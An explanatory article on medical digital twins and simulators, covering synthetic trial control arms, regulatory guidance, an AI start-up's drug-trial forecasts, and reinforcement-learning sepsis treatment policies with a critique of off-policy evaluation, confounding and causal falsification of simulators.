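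An error of this size is plausible. Care may have improved since the earlier patients were treated, or the trial may attract healthier volunteers. Participants may also do better because nurses see them every month. Old records can't rule out such errors, since doctors chose the recorded treatments for reasons that also affected patients' outcomes.

A compromise is to randomise fewer people to placebo and add twins to the control group. If analysts give the twins half the weight in the control average, half of the twins' error enters the result. This can be worth it when a disease is too rare for a full control group, or when the drug's effect is so large that a one-point error hardly matters. It is hard to justify for a common disease and a modest effect, as in most Alzheimer's research.

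### What regulators ask about a simulation

Under current guidance, regulators assess a simulator for a particular context of use, meaning the specific question that the simulation is supposed to answer. Balmus and colleagues trace this principle to a 2018 engineering standard for medical devices. The FDA adopted it in its 2023 guidance on computer models of devices, and ICH M15, an international guideline for drug development, followed in January 2026. Under both, a company has to say how much a decision depends on the model and what would happen if the decision were wrong, and it has to provide stronger evidence when the risk is greater.

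Another criterion in ICH M15 is how far the proposed use departs from normal practice. Using a virtual cohort to answer a question that would ordinarily need a clinical trial is a large departure. Using the UVA/Padova simulator was a much smaller one, because it replaced an animal test and a human trial still followed. The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, passed in 2022, removed the US legal requirement for animal tests before human trials and explicitly allowed computer models as an alternative.

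Simulations also compete with animal experiments in testing drug safety. Some drugs disturb the heart's rhythm by blocking the channels that carry electrical currents through heart cells. In a 2017 study described by Balmus and colleagues, Passini and colleagues simulated the effects of 62 compounds on 1,213 virtual heart cells, each with slightly different channels. The simulations classified the compounds' known risk to patients with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for experiments on rabbit hearts. With 62 compounds, the margin of error on the 89 per cent is about 8 percentage points either way. CiPA, a programme supported by the FDA, promotes this kind of model for assessing the risk.

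Evidence from new patients is harder to find when the question is whether a drug works. In one of the better examples in the review, researchers fitted a model of pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare disease of the lung's blood vessels, to five clinical trials and then tested it against a sixth that followed patients for longer. Most studies define their model's purpose less rigorously. For each of five organ systems, Balmus and colleagues picked the study that came closest to the ICH M15 guideline, and four of the five hadn't defined a context of use.

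The FDA's 2023 guidance gives no specific recommendations for generating virtual patients or running trials on them. The review found no dedicated route to approval for simulated drug trials. It describes the new frameworks as largely untested on models that link cells, tissues and organs.

### Predictions shared before the results

Companies can sell simulated trials without a regulator's approval, because drugmakers and investors may use any forecast they like to decide which drugs to back. In October 2026, the Reuters article *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) reported that the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT simulates people who match a trial's entry criteria and then simulates the drug's effect on them. Some such simulations take a month or less.

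In July the company had given Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials whose results were still unknown. This is much better evidence than reproducing old trials, since the company couldn't adjust its model to fit the answer. Six results had arrived by October. In December two more followed, for the lupus drug litifilimab, whose failure the company had also predicted:

| Drug | Forecast | Result |
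|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran (muscular dystrophy) | Insignificant benefit | Missed its goal |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Success |
| Wainua (heart disease) | Weak benefit | Weak benefit |
| Ziltivekimab (heart disease, first trial) | Failure | Failure |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Success |
| Pelacarsen (heart disease) | Success | Failure |
| Litifilimab (systemic lupus, two trials) | Failure | Both missed their goal |

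The del-desiran forecast was bold because Novartis had expected the drug to earn $5 billion a year at its peak. The company's shares fell 11 per cent when the trial failed.

Still, BioinvestGPT's record is too short to show much. About 12 per cent of drug candidates win approval, so predicting failure for every candidate would be right 88 per cent of the time. On six candidates picked at random, this method would get at least five right 84 per cent of the time. Late-stage trials succeed more often than 12 per cent of the time, and two of the six in Reuters' October count succeeded. Predicting failure every time would therefore have got four of those six right, compared with BioinvestGPT's five.

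Counting the lupus trials, the company got seven out of eight forecasts right and the pessimist got six. The two lupus trials tested the same drug on the same disease, so they count as little more than one extra success. A forecaster with a true accuracy of only two thirds would get at least five out of six right about 35 per cent of the time. It would take a little over 40 independent forecasts to distinguish an accuracy of five in six from one of two in three. Those would have to include every forecast the company made, because a company that forecasts many different trials could otherwise publicise only its successes.

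The lupus result also has two explanations. *Biogen’s closely watched lupus drug delivers mixed results in late-stage trials* (Bell, 2026) reports that the two trials had more than 1,100 participants, and that patients on the drug did somewhat better, but not significantly so. BioinvestGPT may have been right that the drug was "suboptimal" for these patients. But Biogen's Diana Gallagher had pointed out before the results that only two biologic drugs had ever been approved for lupus, so a model that relies on past data might predict failure for any new one. *Litifilimab Meets Primary End Point in CLE, Misses in SLE* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a third trial, in a form of lupus that affects the skin, met its main goal. A forecast for that trial would have helped to separate the two explanations, because a model that predicted failure for every new lupus drug would have got it wrong.

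### A wrong mechanism and a cancelled trial

BioinvestGPT wrongly predicted the outcome for pelacarsen, a drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol. The drug didn't reduce major heart attacks and strokes. Co-founder Bragi Lovetrue told Reuters that "we got the mechanism wrong", because the simulation ignored inherited differences in the particle's size. The same error affected every virtual patient, so simulating more of them wouldn't have exposed it.

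The same limit applies to SIRIUS, a much larger simulation, described by Balmus and colleagues, of another heart drug. Its developers used 204,691 virtual patients to predict that inclisiran would cut the risk of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 25.2 per cent over five years. With that many patients the random error is tiny, but the prediction's accuracy still depends on the equations for how plaque grows and ruptures. The developers deserve credit for publishing a number before the five-year trials finished. If the real reduction turns out to be 10 per cent, their forecast will be shown to be wrong, whereas a simple prediction that the drug would work would have seemed correct.

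Even a mediocre simulator could be valuable to a drugmaker. Suppose a company has 100 candidates, 12 of which would win approval, and a simulator that correctly classifies 80 per cent of both the good and the bad candidates. If the company tests only those with a favourable forecast, it runs 27 programmes instead of 100 and about 35 per cent of them succeed, but it abandons two or three drugs that would have won approval.

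Francisco Beca, the chief medical officer of QuantHealth, a competitor, asked Reuters whether it is still ethical to put patients through a trial that will probably fail. He and other experts said that human trials will always be necessary. If companies cancel every trial with a bad forecast, though, they will have results only for drugs that were predicted to succeed, and nobody will be able to tell whether the simulator wrongly predicts failure for 2% of good drugs or 10%. Drugmakers could measure this by running a few of the trials with bad forecasts, chosen at random from those that doctors consider safe and worthwhile.

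## Sepsis: treatment policies judged without trying them

In a drug trial, researchers give real patients the drug being tested, even if they also use digital twins to predict outcomes. Sepsis researchers have used hospital records both to train treatment policies and to judge them, without testing the policies on patients.

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by the body's response to an infection. In its worst form, septic shock, fluids given through a drip can't keep blood pressure up. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, puts hospital mortality from septic shock at over 40 per cent. Doctors traditionally give fluids until they stop helping, usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight (2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram person). If the shock persists, they add vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure,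 aiming for an average above 65 mmHg. Doctors still disagree about the right balance. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, while too much fluid can build up in the lungs or harm the kidneys.

Doctors revisit this decision every few hours. Blood pressure responds quickly, but a policy that raises it can still make the patient more likely to die. The outcome that matters is survival, which researchers often measure after 90 days.

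The best-known attempt to learn a better policy is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London presented in 2018 as a proof of concept. It grouped patients' conditions into clusters and used reinforcement learning on old records to estimate which combination of fluid and vasopressor doses worked best in each. Many later studies use the same four-hour steps and 25 possible actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor.

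Such policies were hard to judge from the start. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review, describes an early policy whose developers compared its recommended doses with the doses doctors had given. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed. This may not show that the policy was good, because doctors probably depart from usual doses mainly when a patient is unusually ill. A policy that recommended a typical dose to everyone could produce the same pattern.

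### The world model behind SepsisAgent

In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe SepsisAgent, a language model that tries out doses on a learned simulator before recommending one. They trained the simulator on 70 per cent of 20,092 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. Each four-hour step has 42 variables, such as heart rate, blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. About 33 per cent of the patients died within 90 days.

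A recurrent neural network reads a patient's steps in order and keeps a running summary of 128 numbers. The history matters because a blood pressure of 65 after a day of vasopressors is more worrying than the same reading on arrival. One part of the model uses the summary and a proposed dose to predict whether the patient will need a ventilator, then gives an average and a spread for each changing measurement four hours later. Another part reads 48 hours of conditions and treatments and predicts the chance of death within 90 days.

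To treat a simulated patient, SepsisAgent proposes up to three dose combinations at a time, reads the predicted responses, and either requests more predictions or prescribes. Its language model first learned from about 100,000 written examples of clinical reasoning and 1,000 examples of consulting the simulator, which GPT-4.1 had written around doctors' recorded choices. It then practised on patients in the same simulator, earning 15 points if the patient survived and losing 15 if the patient died. It also earned smaller rewards when lactate and organ function improved, and lost points for breaking treatment guidelines.

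This training mattered because language models without it often used the simulator badly. With access to the simulator, Gemini 3 Flash's estimated value (explained below) fell from 8.17 to 4.05, while o3's rose from 8.32 to 8.78. The general-purpose models tended to choose treatments that quickly improved blood pressure, without accounting for the later harm from heavy doses. Four human experts confirmed overdosing by these models in 7 to 10 per cent of 241 cases, compared with 0.8 per cent for SepsisAgent.

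The simulator predicts who will die fairly well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 80 per cent of the time. Its average error in predicting a patient's next measurements is 0.316 on a normalised scale. Neither figure measures how well it predicts the difference between the effects of two doses, which is what the agent needs.

An example that Wu and colleagues publish gives some reason for doubt. SepsisAgent compared three amounts of fluid for a 76-year-old man, chose the largest, and received a new prediction of his condition after that treatment:

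| | At the start | Low fluid | Medium fluid | Very high fluid | Very high fluid, after choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 64 | 51 | 61 | 82 | 54 |
| Average blood pressure (mmHg) | 70 | 70 | 81 | 83 | 77 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 | – |
| Platelets (thousands per microlitre) | 151 | 59 | 220 | 180 | – |

The two predictions for very high fluid differ by 28 beats per minute, almost as much as the predictions for different doses. A platelet count is also very unlikely to fall by 60 per cent in four hours with a little fluid and rise by 46 per cent with more. The last prediction included a liver enzyme level of −10.7 units per litre, which is impossible. Wu and colleagues write that the simulator returns its average prediction, but an average wouldn't change between two identical requests, so these numbers look more like random draws.

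SepsisAgent picked a very high fluid dose because of the lactate and blood pressure predicted for it. If those predictions looked good partly by chance, the optimizer's curse applies, and averaging many predictions for each dose would be safer. We can't tell from one example how often this happens.

### Estimating survival from other people's treatment

To score the finished agent, Wu and colleagues used 725 held-out stays and three methods of off-policy evaluation, which estimates the return of one policy from records made under another. The simplest gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the agent would have done:

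$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i W_i\,G_i}{\sum_i W_i},\qquad W_i=\prod_t\frac{p^{\text{agent}}_{it}}{p^{\text{doctors}}_{it}}$$

Here $G_i$ is patient $i$'s return and $W_i$ is that patient's weight. The fraction is the agent's probability of choosing the dose recorded at step $t$ divided by the doctors' probability. A second method, the doubly robust estimate, adds predictions from a fitted value model. The third method applies the weights step by step.

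| Policy | Doubly robust | Weighted by patient | Weighted by step | Follows guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 | 94.8% |
| WD3QNE (earlier learned policy) | 8.72 | 12.07 | 23.20 | 87.6% |
| o3 with the simulator and guidelines | 9.46 | 10.27 | 22.95 | 96.9% |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 | 98.0% |

SepsisAgent scored best on two of the three estimates and followed the guidelines most often. It recommended extreme underdoses or overdoses in 0.22 per cent of decisions, compared with 0.54 per cent for doctors.

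The values can be roughly converted into death rates by ignoring the smaller rewards. If 33 per cent of patients die, averaging +15 for each survivor and −15 for each death gives about 5.1, close to the doctors' first two scores. A score of 10.0 would mean that only about 17 per cent die. This implies that different doses of two standard treatments would halve deaths, an effect large enough to make the estimate suspect.

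This result may rest on few patients. If doctors and a policy that always picks one dose agreed on 70 per cent of decisions, independently at each step, only about 10 of the 725 patients would have received the policy's recommended dose at every step of a 12-step treatment. The step-by-step method can also overstate scores, because it averages over only the patients still in the data at each step. If two patients survive and each earn 15 points, one at step 1 and the other at step 2, the method gives 7.5 + 15 = 22.5, more than either patient earned. This may explain why the doctors' score doubles under that method.

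### Training and scoring on the same records

SepsisAgent's scores at least come from real patients' outcomes, whereas Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use a simulator for the final score in *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models*. They took data on about 12,600 patients from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, and trained a policy on 5,000 of them. Diffusion models, which generate predictions by refining random noise, learned how patients' conditions and rewards follow from treatment. The reward was the negative of a standard organ-failure score four hours later, so it didn't directly include survival. With a discount factor of 0.7 per step, a reward one day away counted for 12 per cent of an immediate one.

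To test the policy, Chen and colleagues fitted a second simulator and ran the policy on simulated patients. Each simulated patient started in the condition of a real patient whose data had not been used to train the policy. The policy scored −5.33, compared with −5.59 for doctors, −5.88 for the uncertainty-penalty method MOPO and −8.27 for random treatment. Chen and colleagues don't specify which patients they used to fit the second simulator.

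A second simulator doesn't help detect an error that both simulators learned from the records. For example, Chen and colleagues summarise the measurements in each four-hour window as the patient's condition and the drugs given in the same window as the action. If a nurse starts a vasopressor in the first hour, most of the blood-pressure readings used to describe the patient before treatment are actually taken after it starts. Any simulator fitted to this data can mistake the drug's effect for the patient's original condition, and a second one with the same error would appear to confirm the first.

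The same problem limits SepsisAgent's held-out test. Held-out patients can show whether a model merely memorised its training data, but the same doctors chose their treatments, for the same unrecorded reasons. Wu and colleagues also tested the agent on 2,862 stays from MIMIC-III, where it again beat the doctors on all three estimates. This is some evidence that the agent works on older data, but those patients were in the same hospital.

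### A perfect forecast with the wrong treatment effect

Confounding can make a simulator's treatment effects wrong even if its predictions match every record. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical recorded measurements, but half of them look much worse to the doctor at the bedside, perhaps because their skin is cold and mottled. Nobody records this. The doctors give a vasopressor to 80 per cent of the sicker patients and 20 per cent of the others. The drug helps both groups:

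| | Number treated | Deaths among treated | Number untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Less sick | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 60 (15%) |
| All, as recorded | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 110 (22%) |

A simulator has access only to the bottom row. It predicts 34 per cent mortality with the drug and 22 per cent without it, and both predictions will match new records from the same hospital. A policy trained in the simulator will therefore withhold the drug. Mortality would then rise from the current 28 per cent to 32.5 per cent, whereas treating everyone would reduce it to 25 per cent.

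The harmful policy would also pass off-policy evaluation. The estimate of mortality if the drug were never given would come from the 500 untreated patients, 22 per cent of whom died.

Caution about unfamiliar treatments doesn't solve this problem either. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, train a language model to imitate doctors, draw several doses from it, and use a separate value model to choose among them. With eight draws, a dose that the language model proposes 1 per cent of the time can't be chosen more than about 8 per cent of the time. This keeps the policy close to ordinary practice, and its estimated value on held-out patients was higher than the doctors'. But in the example above, both giving and withholding the drug are ordinary practice, so an uncertainty penalty wouldn't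 apply to either, and the value model would choose the wrong one.

SepsisAgent's 42 variables should reduce confounding, since they cover much of what doctors consider. Researchers can't tell from the records how much remains.

### Refuting a twin without certifying it

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, ask what such records can establish about a simulator, or "twin". They call a twin correct if, for every starting condition and every sequence of treatments, its outcomes have the same distribution as real patients' outcomes would. A correct twin needn't predict what happens to each individual.

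By this definition, researchers cannot certify a twin from ordinary hospital data without adding an assumption, however much data they have. The records never show what would have happened if a patient had received a different treatment, and many different answers fit them. Researchers could, in principle, certify a twin if they knew that doctors' choices depended only on recorded information and chance. A randomised trial guarantees this, but it is usually doubtful for ordinary records.

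Records can still prove a twin wrong. Suppose 30 per cent of similar patients received a treatment and 20 per cent of those patients died. How many would have died if everyone had received it? The treated patients who died make up 6 per cent of the whole group. In the best case, none of the other 70 per cent would have died under the treatment, so the answer is 6 per cent. In the worst case all of them would have, which gives 76 per cent. In general,

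$$pm\;\le\;q\;\le\;pm+(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of patients who received the treatment, $m$ is the death rate among them, and $q$ is the death rate if everyone had received it. The economist Charles Manski published this type of bound in 1990. It holds however strong the confounding is.

A twin that predicts 80 per cent mortality is therefore wrong, provided there are enough patients to rule out chance. But we can't use these records to refute a twin that predicts 50 per cent, even if the true figure is 15 per cent and the prediction is badly wrong.

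The range narrows when most patients receive the same treatment. If 95 per cent received it and 20 per cent of them died, the limits are 19 and 24 per cent, so a prediction of 27 per cent would fail. The distance between a twin's prediction and the recorded average is therefore a poor guide to whether the twin is wrong, because a 7-point gap is enough to refute the twin here but a 30-point gap was not enough in the previous example.

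Sequences of treatments are harder, because few patients follow any particular one. Suppose a twin predicts what happens to patients who get fluids, still have low blood pressure an hour later, and then get a vasopressor. Of 100 patients, 90 get fluids. Blood pressure stays low in 30 of those 90, and 27 of the 30 get the vasopressor. If researchers consider all 100 patients regardless of blood pressure, only 27 per cent follow the sequence, and the range is 73 points wide.

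Cornish and colleagues show how to use the blood pressure as well. Their method drops the 60 patients whose pressure recovered after fluids, since the question isn't about them, but must keep the 10 who never got fluids, because nobody knows whether their pressure would have stayed low. Of the remaining 40 patients, 27 followed the sequence, so the range shrinks to 32.5 points. Cornish and colleagues prove that no method can give narrower limits without further assumptions.

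An extra assumption can make the limits much narrower. In the example with 30 per cent treated, suppose doctors are confident that the untreated patients, if treated, would have died at between half and twice the rate of the treated ones. Their death rate with treatment would then be between 10 and 40 per cent, and the rate for the whole group would be between 13 and 34 per cent. A twin predicting 50 per cent would now fail the test, but that result is valid only if the doctors' assumption is right.

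The test can detect a learned simulator that fits the records badly, but not one that has accurately learned their confounding. The recorded death rate $m$ always lies between the two limits, so a simulator that reproduces the records perfectly will always pass. In the vasopressor example, half of the patients received the drug and 34 per cent of those died, so the limits are 17 and 67 per cent. Both the simulator's 34 per cent and the true 25 per cent fall between them.

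### Testing the Pulse physiology engine

Cornish and colleagues applied their method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. Its developers had checked it against values from the medical literature and expert opinion. Pulse relies on equations that describe the body, so its results could differ from hospital records in ways that those of a simulator fitted to the records wouldn't.

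The team compared the first four hours of intensive care for 11,677 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III with data from 26,115 simulated patients. They chose which questions to ask using 5 per cent of the real patients, whom they set aside so that the test data wouldn't influence the choice. Each question specified a group of patients, a sequence of fluid and vasopressor doses, and one of 14 measurements, such as heart rate or sodium. This produced 1,442 hypotheses, half testing whether Pulse's average was too low and half whether it was too high. The team capped extreme measurements so that best and worst cases existed, and corrected for the number of tests to keep the chance of even one false rejection to at most 5 per cent.

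Pulse failed at least one test on most of the 14 measurements:

| Measurement | Hypotheses tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 94 | 24 |
| Sodium | 94 | 21 |
| Potassium | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
| Glucose | 96 | 5 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 |

Pulse's errors were in a consistent direction for each measurement, with chloride levels and skin temperatures too low and sodium and glucose levels too high. A developer can use this to decide which equations to examine, and a user can avoid relying on those outputs for sepsis patients. With Manski's original bounds, which ignore what happens between treatments, the team rejected only one hypothesis about chloride and none about potassium.

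The small number of rejections for blood pressure isn't evidence that Pulse predicts it well. The limits may have been too wide to expose its errors, or the groups may have been too small. The method also assumes that future patients resemble those in the records, who were all in one hospital between 2001 and 2012.

Simply comparing Pulse's predictions with patient records would sometimes have misled the researchers. For two groups of patients, Pulse's predicted glucose levels differed from the recorded ones in almost the same way, but the test rejected Pulse for only one group. In another pair of cases, the test rejected only the predictions that looked closer to the records.

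### What a prospective trial would add

These simulators are still worth developing because many patients with septic shock die, doctors disagree on the best treatment, and an agent can't learn by experimenting on people. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-term goal of helping doctors anticipate a patient's decline and compare treatments before choosing one. Even an imperfect simulator could help researchers decide which treatment rules deserve a trial.

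The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a model with a simpler task. It used the first 24 hours of data from 3,014 patients to predict their fluid requirements on the second day, with 77.8 per cent accuracy. A hospital can check such a forecast the next day. However, the fluid a patient receives depends on the doctor's judgement as well as the patient's needs, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the dose was right.

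Evidence from actual use is scarce. For *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. Most current work tests models on past data, handles one narrow task or hasn't been used with patients. Fan and colleagues call for prospective tests at several hospitals. Wu and colleagues say SepsisAgent isn't intended for clinical use.

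A hospital could begin by running an agent silently, without showing its advice to doctors. This would test whether the agent can handle late or missing data and measure how often its advice differs from the doctors' decisions. It wouldn't establish which was better, because the patients would still receive the doctors' treatment.

That requires a randomised trial. Researchers could limit the trial to decisions where doctors consider two doses reasonable and the agent prefers one, then assign the dose by chance, which would remove the confounding. The results would also test the simulator. Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, recommends comparing a twin's average treatment effect with the effect in a trial. In the vasopressor example, the simulator matches the records for both treated and untreated patients but predicts that the drug increases mortality by 12 points.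 A trial would find that the drug reduces mortality by 7.5 points.

Laudy adds that agreement on one treatment is weaker evidence about another when the two work differently. A simulator that is accurate for two similar doses of one drug may be wrong about a new drug. Even a trial can't verify everything a twin might predict, because researchers never observe the same patient's outcome under both treatments being compared. They can check the average effect for a group, but if 30 per cent of patients die under each treatment, the choice may make no difference to anyone, or each treatment may save some patients who would die under the other.

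A trial needs more patients to detect a smaller benefit. SepsisAgent's score implies a fall in mortality from roughly 33 to 17 per cent, and by the formula for A/B tests, detecting that would take about 120 patients per group. A fall from 33 to 30 per cent would still save 3 lives per 100 patients, but detecting it would take about 3,800 patients per group.
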